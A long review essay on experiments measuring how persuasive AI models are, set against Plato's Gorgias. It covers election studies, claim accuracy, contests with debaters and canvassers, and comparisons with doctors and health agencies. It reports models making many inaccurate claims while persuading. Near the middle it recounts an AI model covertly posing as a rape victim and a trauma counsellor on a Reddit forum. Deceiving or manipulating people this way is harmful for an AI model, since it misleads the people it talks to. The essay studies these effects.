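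The feeling of having learned something was not a reliable sign of accuracy. People felt they had learned about as much from Grok-3, when more than half of its claims were inaccurate, as from the older GPT-4o, when about one in six were inaccurate. These conversations also changed people's opinions, whereas nobody measured whether the Dr Fox lecture affected beliefs.

### Three elections, with and without facts

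Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested more directly whether facts matter. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In Canada and Poland, they instructed some of the models to avoid facts and evidence.

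The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants and conversations of roughly six minutes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This effect is much smaller than those in the British experiments, perhaps because people have firmer views about a famous candidate than about most policies. It is still larger than the typical effect of traditional video advertisements, according to the abstract of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*.

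Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how many more people per hundred chose a candidate after talking to a model that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
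| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare two groups that heard opposite cases, so each figure combines the effects of two persuaders. The effect of one persuader, measured against a neutral control group, would presumably be about half as large.

In Canada, conversations with the ordinary pro-Poilievre model raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when researchers told the model to avoid facts. They randomised this instruction, so the result is better evidence than a correlation with claim counts. But the same instruction made no reliable difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate. In the American experiment, models that discussed the candidates' policies did not shift votes reliably more than models that discussed their personalities.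 Nature Asia (2025) nevertheless summarises the research as a whole as finding facts and evidence more persuasive than arguments about personality.

Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Rational listeners in the cheap talk model would have ignored whatever they couldn't check, but these voters didn't. That wasn't necessarily foolish, because a voter could in principle look up a politician's record, and someone who selects only favourable facts may still tell her something true and new.

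### How accuracy fell as persuasion rose

To check the claims in the British conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each of 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' lenient threshold for calling a claim accurate. The scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, but that comparison used only claims made by the older GPT-4o, which was one of the more accurate models.

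The instructions and models that increased persuasion mostly reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts, even though that instruction asked for high-quality information. Multiplying these shares by the claim counts suggests that a listener heard roughly 17 accurate claims and more than ten inaccurate ones under the instruction to use facts, compared with about seven and two under the other instructions. She got more true information, but the number of false claims rose about fivefold, and she had no easy way to tell which were which.

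The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate overall than the older version. In the second study, GPT-3.5, a much older model, had a share of inaccurate claims about 13 points lower than GPT-4.5's and was 3 points less persuasive. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with all these methods combined. They trained a statistical model to predict which conditions would work best, picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and measured their actual effect:

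| | Most persuasive set-up | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, everyone | 15.9 points | 9.4 points |
| Persuasive effect, people who initially disagreed | 26.1 points | 15.2 points |
| Claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims | 30.0% | 16.0% |

These figures are from the published version. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reported 26.5 points for people who disagreed and 22.1 claims, with 29.7% inaccurate, so the revision did not change the conclusion.

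But a persuader doesn't always have to give up accuracy. Among the models with identical training in conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasion. In the third study, with instructions to use facts, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o, and 72% of its claims were accurate, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell when the researchers pushed a given model to make more claims or chose its replies only for how persuasive they would be, and neither method rewarded accuracy.

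### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Persuasive conversations might contain more false claims because false claims are persuasive. A persuader who is free to invent can always produce a statistic that suits the argument. Alternatively, the inaccuracy might be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 28 claims in a conversation may run out of well-documented ones and turn to doubtful ones, which are no more persuasive than the rest.

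Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points and lowered persuasion by 0.7 points, though the drop in persuasion could be due to chance. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product.

The test is weak, because the model's claims were hardly less accurate than before. Models with the ordinary instruction made about nine claims per conversation in that study, so a 2.5-point increase means about one more false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, so few extra ones would barely affect the average. The comparison is therefore too weak to support the line in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "AIs are equally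 persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying".

A second analysis gives the by-product explanation better support. The researchers compared all the conditions in each study and estimated how opinion change varied with the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held constant, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any study. In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 (0.31 − 0.30). In the second study, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

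These figures don't establish that listeners could tell true claims from false ones, because the conditions differed in much besides accuracy. Grok-3, for example, was the least accurate model in the third study and one of the less persuasive, but its replies may have been worse in other ways. It is safer to conclude that nothing in these experiments indicates an advantage for false claims, and that including them does not visibly reduce persuasion by much. The newer GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive when instructed to use facts, even though its claims became less accurate and a listener who knew this would have given each one less weight.

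### Whether the persuader needs to know much

The most striking result for Plato's question comes from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop. After ordinary training in conversation, it moved opinion by 5.9 points. Using a reward model to choose its replies raised this by 51%, to 9.0 points, slightly more than the 8.6 points for the older GPT-4o, a far larger model. The researchers warn that people with modest resources could use the same method to build persuasive systems without the safeguards that large companies apply.

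The small model became more persuasive without learning anything more about politics, which resembles Gorgias beating the doctor, but it relied on a large model to choose its replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and it evaluated every candidate reply before the participant saw one. So the result shows that a small model can persuade as well as a large one when a large model selects its replies. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a smaller reward model, which might choose less well.

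The small model also had knowledge to draw on. Before the reward model was used, about 71% of its claims in the second study were accurate, close to the 70% for GPT-4.5. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had much less knowledge, persuaded hardly anyone, and only 40% of its claims were accurate. Among models with the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 5 points of accuracy and 1.8 points of persuasion.

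This pattern fits the idea that a persuader needs a stock of information, but doesn't prove it. Larger models also write more coherently and follow a conversation better, and the experiments can't separate those skills from stored knowledge. A tiny model with muddled replies would fail to persuade even if every fact in them were correct.

Still, about four in five of the claims across all the conversations were accurate, so the typical model was more like Cicero's well-briefed orator than a neighbour who makes up his figures. A large store of mostly accurate information made the models persuasive for whichever conclusion the researchers assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. They later tested this prediction in a contest with champion debaters.

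### Accuracy on the political left and right

If a persuader draws on stored information, its accuracy may depend on which side it defends. According to Nature Asia, Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for the rival, although all were instructed to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also write that chatbots' facts are less accurate for right-wing positions. They see a risk that AI persuasion will exploit imbalances in what the models "know" and so spread more inaccuracies on one side than on the other.

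The difference may arise because the models' training text contains more inaccurate arguments for these candidates, which the models repeat, or fewer good arguments, so that the models run out of accurate material sooner. An automated fact-checker that relied on politically slanted sources could also create part of the difference. The finding concerns six politicians in three elections, and it doesn't show that right-wing positions are generally harder to defend with accurate claims.

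The less accurate side did not clearly persuade fewer people. In the United States, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after conversations with a model that supported her, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after conversations with one that supported him. In Canada, Carney's share rose by 5.0 points, averaged over models that used facts and models that avoided them. Poilievre's rose by 7.2 and 2.5 points in those two conditions, which average about the same. These figures compare voting intentions before and after the conversations, without a neutral control group, and the candidates differed in many ways besides the accuracy of the case for them. Still, a voter could have learned little about the accuracy of a model's case from how persuasive it was.

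## AI systems against trained human persuaders

The largest contests between AI systems and skilled humans have matched the AI against champion debaters, professional fundraisers and political consultants. These people were expert persuaders, but none were recruited for knowing the issues. An AI that beats them is more persuasive than trained persuaders, at least in writing. These contests don't show whether it could also out-argue a doctor about medicine, the kind of contest Gorgias boasted he could win.

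Hackenburg and colleagues ran the main series of contests between October 2025 and May 2026, and revised their paper that November. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants exchanged typed messages with a persuader about one of ten British policy positions, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told these models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

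| Human persuaders | Number | Background | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Members of an online survey panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

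The researchers gave the experts good reason to try hard, offering them cash bonuses of £1,000 and paying the canvassers £140 an hour. The debaters researched the issues and each had five practice conversations with real participants. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance.

In the first two studies, the AI models moved opinion by 13.9 points. Training helped the humans, since the AI's lead over the debaters was 3.6 points smaller than its lead over random laypeople. But people within the same group differed little in persuasiveness, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average debater would still have trailed the AI by about three points.

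In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts, and the AI still led by 6.0 points.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and read what the AI would have written at key moments. The debaters still finished about four points behind the AI.

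The researchers also handicapped the AI by restricting the length of its messages and the speed of its replies to what the debaters had managed in the first study.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |

Restricting the length took some work, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the conversations already collected, then the target for the remaining conversations is

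ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the desired average was 51 words, and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much and how fast it writes, rather than from any special insight into what to say. Matching the debaters at human speed is still impressive, since they were champions who had just been coached.

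The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the study can't show which mattered more. A long, instant reply contains more information, but it may also give the reader less time to think of objections.

The contest's rules also disadvantaged the humans in this respect. To keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A real campaign office would have prepared paragraphs on file, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a debater who could paste them in might have closed part of the gap.

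The researchers attribute the AI's lead to claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

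This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, though again nobody randomised that number directly. Each further claim probably adds less than the one before. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, leaving out 25 claims would have lost the restricted AI 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2.

### What the listeners noticed and what they knew

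The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. With only 13 groups, that difference alone is weak evidence. But participants' ratings also suggest that they couldn't tell which claims were accurate. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

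Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the result doesn't show that the AI won by making things up. Participants gave the more accurate models little credit for their accuracy, so a company that wants its model to persuade people has no commercial reason to make it accurate unless someone other than the listener checks its claims.

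Socrates thought an orator would be more persuasive than a doctor only before people who don't know the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is in the direction Socrates would expect, but the AI's lead among the more knowledgeable participants was still more than three quarters as large as its lead among the others.

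This is only a loose test of Plato's claim. The human persuaders weren't subject experts either, so the AI wasn't competing against people with expert knowledge. The participants who knew more were also still far from being specialists. Someone who follows the news about housing policy can't check 37 claims about it in 14 minutes.

### Consultants and campaign advertisements

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, against eight American political consultants. The consultants wrote messages of under 200 words for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages were about the same length on average. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, took part. Those in the treatment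 groups read one message on each issue, so GPT-4 couldn't benefit from writing faster.

GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants when it argued that elections are rigged (by 4.1 points), and when it argued for deportations (3.4) and against vaccine mandates (6.3). The deportation result is not reliable after a correction for testing several issues. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ reliably when they argued the opposite side of each issue.

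All eight consultants were Democrats, so the AI's advantage appeared only where they had to argue against their own party. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, which makes it less likely that they put less effort into them. They may have found it hard to write well for a position they rejected, or have known fewer of the arguments that appeal to people who hold it, problems GPT-4 didn't have.

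When the consultants argued for their own side, an AI model from 2023 equalled them, much as the restricted AI equalled the coached debaters. The comparison used only three human messages for each position, and consultants usually work with colleagues and have more time. In the same study, telling GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of the reader's own party did not reliably make it more persuasive overall.

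*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Money and signatures

People lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey, so Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to either one of 18 canvassers from the firm or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves in practice.

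The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded 6 more people per hundred to give than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the paper overstates this result, because giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The firm's record supports the objection, since its donors gave an average of about £36 of their own money, whereas the participants were deciding about a bonus they had just received. The canvassers were probably also more used to talking than to typing. The experiment shows that AI persuasion can affect what people do, but "three times as effective as a professional fundraiser" applies only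 to small sums and written conversations.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked with AI models about real petitions, on subjects like nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their names and email addresses, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. No human persuaders took part for comparison.

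The second study compared eight strategies. Facts and evidence about the issue worked best for increasing support for the petition, as in earlier research on opinions, but worked worst for getting people to sign:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a specific plan for when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
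| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

Across all the strategies, there was no detectable link between how much a strategy changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. In the first study, the versions of the AI that people said taught them most also changed opinions most, but got no more signatures. The comparison across strategies could easily have missed a moderate link, though, because with about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on each signing effect is up to four points, and the effects differ by only 7.5 points.

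The researchers' further analysis suggests a reason for the difference. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. New facts can persuade the first group, but the second group already agrees and needs prompting to act.

Gorgias's patients may have been in the second group. If they already believed their doctors and were only frightened, knowing more medicine would not have helped Gorgias much in persuading them.

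### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Of those in the first three studies, 2,782 rated the same policy positions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (could be chance) |

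About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. This is less than the 36% to 42% that the 2025 experiments found after one month, as one would expect after a longer gap. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically reliable. When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser, had no detectable effect on donations.

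Some of the effect remained ten months later, so at least some participants probably did change their minds. Someone who moves a slider to please the researchers has no reason to give the same answer that much later. The lasting effect also counts against the idea that the amount of text had merely overwhelmed people. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

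Still, a single conversation in January would do little to win a vote in November. How much AI persuasion matters in practice may depend on whether people have such conversations repeatedly. No participant in these experiments talked to the AI about the same issue week after week.

### The missing effect on elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on politics so far, even if AI systems can out-persuade champion debaters. His evidence comes mainly from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. They lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better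 than the polls predicted.

He also looks at political campaigns that used chatbots to text with voters, the closest real-world equivalent to the experiments. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Foreign influence operations have also had little success. OpenAI's first report on them described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

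In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The model writes almost for free, but theSaving is only a quarter to a half because attention still costs money. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, which also suggests that attention is scarce.

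These are strong reasons to doubt that AI persuasion is deciding elections, but much weaker reasons to doubt the experiments. An AI-generated advertisement is an ordinary advertisement that was cheaper to make, and it can't answer a viewer's objections. Parties also lose elections, and polls turn out wrong, for many reasons unrelated to advertising.

Even the text messages fit the laboratory results. The American experiment on the 2024 election implies that one AI persuader changes voting intentions by about 1.5 points. If a campaign contacted 100,000 voters and 1,700 replied, it would therefore gain about 25 votes, or 0.025% of the people it contacted. No poll could detect so small a gain, so the election results would look the same whether the AI was as persuasive as the experiments suggest or persuaded nobody.

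Linch describes a covert experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich let an AI model post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The model ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid raters compared similar written arguments by GPT-4o and by humans, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The model on Reddit posed at various times as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Such lies may have helped it, and the ethical rules of most experiments forbid them, so laboratory results could understate what an unscrupulous persuader can do. But people on the forum had asked for arguments, so this case, too, avoids the problem of getting people's attention.

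Linch nevertheless gives the real-world record more weight than the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This conflicts less with Hackenburg and colleagues than it seems, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and influencing a whole society's mood. A model could beat any debater in a 14-minute exchange and still be bad at all of these. In a later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch adds that AI's modest influence today is not very reassuring, because AI could soon exceed the best humans.

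Participants in the main experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the evidence so far suggests that telling them it was an AI might have made them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The topics were trivial, though, and people might defend a political conviction harder.

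The problem of attention also disappears when the listener starts the conversation. A voter can ignore a campaign's text message, but a patient who asks a chatbot whether to take her blood pressure tablets wants an answer, and she may read a long one carefully. Midterm results and reply rates are not evidence about cases like hers. If the chatbot favoured one answer, it could also repeat it every time she asked. Repetition may have less effect than one would fear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in 2026, reports an experiment with that result. The finding may not apply to patients, though, because people hold political views partly out of loyalty to a group, and few patients have that kind of loyalty to a view about tablets.

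## AI systems against doctors, health agencies and other informed sources

Gorgias boasted that he could out-persuade a doctor. Testing whether an AI system can do the same requires comparing it with a doctor or another source that knows the subject. Researchers have compared AI systems with physicians, therapists and government health agencies, but most only asked people to rate written answers.

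A clean test would have the AI system and the informed source answer the same question. Experts who didn't know who wrote which answer would confirm that the AI's was less accurate. The listeners would include some who could check the answers and some who couldn't. Researchers would measure how much each answer changed what listeners believed or did, compared with a control group.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells patients to stop their blood pressure tablets once their readings are normal, and a doctor tells them to continue. Plato's argument implies that the chatbot will persuade more patients than the doctor will, but fewer pharmacists. If the chatbot were right, its success would show only that the better-informed source was more persuasive. High ratings wouldn't show that the chatbot had persuaded patients either, since a patient might rate its answer as clearer and more complete but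 keep taking her tablets.

None of the studies described here meets all these conditions, though a few come close.

### Inaccurate answers that laypeople trusted

The best-known comparison is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 150 patients' questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

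In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written the answers. They rated each answer as if they were the patient.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on all three measures, though these differences could be due to chance. When another group of participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, they were right about half the time.

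It is less clear that the low-accuracy answers were worse than the doctors'. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy even if no physician called it wrong, since three grades of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while physicians who knew the source gave the AI much lower grades.

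The low-accuracy answers were probably worse than a typical doctor's. If the AI's answers overall were about as accurate as the doctors', the worst 44% of them should have been less accurate. But this comparison is rough, because it combines ratings from two sets of graders and participants saw different questions in each of the three groups.

The doctors also wrote badly. One reply, about taping fingers for American football, is a rushed string of advice with several misspellings. Participants said they understood even the low-accuracy AI answers better than the doctors' (4.48 against 3.97 out of 5). This partly supports Plato, because it suggests that an expert can lose by expressing himself poorly. A doctor who wrote more carefully might have done better.

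Other studies find that laypeople like AI answers but don't show that the answers were inaccurate. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated a chatbot's answers to patients' questions higher than physicians' on quality and trust. A review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, concludes that people often judged AI answers more complete than physicians' and that the AI answers generally contained no major harmful errors. Much of the AI's success in such comparisons may therefore come from giving people more information, most of it correct.

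Laypeople sometimes trust doctors more than AI. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies from a chatbot and from physicians to people with cancer. They trusted the two about equally on general education. On medical decisions, they rated the chatbot "not" or "slightly" trustworthy 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians.

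### The same answers before experts and laypeople

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. They used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much smaller, but still present, among people with clinical training.

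This is probably the clearest support for Plato's distinction between the two audiences, because laypeople and doctors faced the same tool and some of its diagnoses were wrong. It is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among less informed participants. The study shows that fluent explanations can make people trust a wrong answer, but no doctor argued against the tool, so it doesn't show whether those explanations would be more persuasive than an expert's explanation of the right answer.

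*Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) compared how ten laypeople and five physicians judged answers from AI models. The laypeople rated all the models' answers favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They trusted Google's Gemini more on answers that physicians rated as more accurate, but found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With so few judges, these links may not appear in a larger study, but the second suggests a difficulty for experts, whose fuller and more accurate answers may need qualifications that make them harder to follow.

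By contrast, in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise compared 70 pairs of answers by physicians and ChatGPT. All of them found more errors in ChatGPT's answers.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found an error in the physician's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
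| Advanced | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

Here ChatGPT was less accurate than the physicians on the same questions, and even the beginner preferred the physicians' answers. The beginner found errors in nearly half of ChatGPT's answers about medicines and so could evidently check some of them, which means this preference doesn't count against Plato as a layperson's would. The beginner and the expert also thought the physicians' language was better. Because the physicians were ahead on both accuracy and language, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

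In other studies the experts themselves approved of the AI. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions* (2025), ordinary users and licensed therapists rated answers by language models and by therapists, and the models' answers scored higher on every measure. If therapists are good judges of such answers, the models' success with users is not a case of persuasion without knowledge. Participants still said they would much rather seek help from a human therapist, so a high rating should not be treated as a sign of what people will do.

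In a randomised study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), doctors who teach internal medicine rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist. These doctors could recognise a gross error, so the AI's advice was presumably mostly sound. But doctors consult specialists about things they don't know well, and on the finer points they may depend on the adviser nearly as much as a patient does.

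### Vaccine messages from a model with no data on COVID-19

*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, compared messages encouraging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 written by GPT-3 with those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the disease had a name, so the model plainly had less information about it than the agency's experts.

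GPT-3's drafts were unreliable. When the researchers gave it two official messages to imitate, 58% of its drafts were accurate, and only 31% were usable without editing. One draft recommended a nonexistent nasal spray called the "CAIV-19" vaccine. GPT-3 did better on general themes such as protecting one's community, where it could draw on what people had written about earlier epidemics and vaccines.

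The researchers then picked ten GPT-3 drafts that were accurate, relevant and meant to persuade, and compared them with ten CDC messages. Each of 852 people read one message without being told its source. They rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and their arguments as stronger, and reported more favourable attitudes to vaccination after reading them. On a nine-point scale centred on zero, unvaccinated people's attitudes averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC message.

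The attitude result is closer to a measure of persuasion than a rating is, because the researchers assigned the messages at random. But it is based on only ten messages from each source, and the researchers didn't measure attitudes in a group that read no message. GPT-3's more colloquial style and more frequent mention of risk may have helped it.

GPT-3 had less knowledge than the CDC, but the messages people read were accurate because the researchers had thrown out the bad ones. The researchers supplied the knowledge the model lacked, much as the doctors in the *Gorgias* had chosen the treatment before Gorgias recommended it. A test of persuasion without knowledge would also have shown participants the rejected drafts.

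### Chatbots against official leaflets

Better measurements exist for vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive no message, read their government's HPV leaflet, or talk to GPT-4o for at least three minutes.

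The researchers told GPT-4o each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version replied in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other replied in at most three conversational sentences at a time. The table shows the persuasive effects in points, relative to parents who received no message.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
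| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (could be chance) | 3.7 (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (could be chance) |

Neither style of chatbot beat the leaflet, and the one with short replies did worse at first. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that only the leaflet had an effect that lasted 45 days. That is true when each is compared with no message, but by then the leaflet's lead over either chatbot was less than three points and could be due to chance.

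Parents also dropped out unevenly. Among those who opened the second survey, 39 and 33 in the two chatbot groups left before answering, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing answers, but if the most reluctant parents left because the chatbot annoyed them, its true effect might be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

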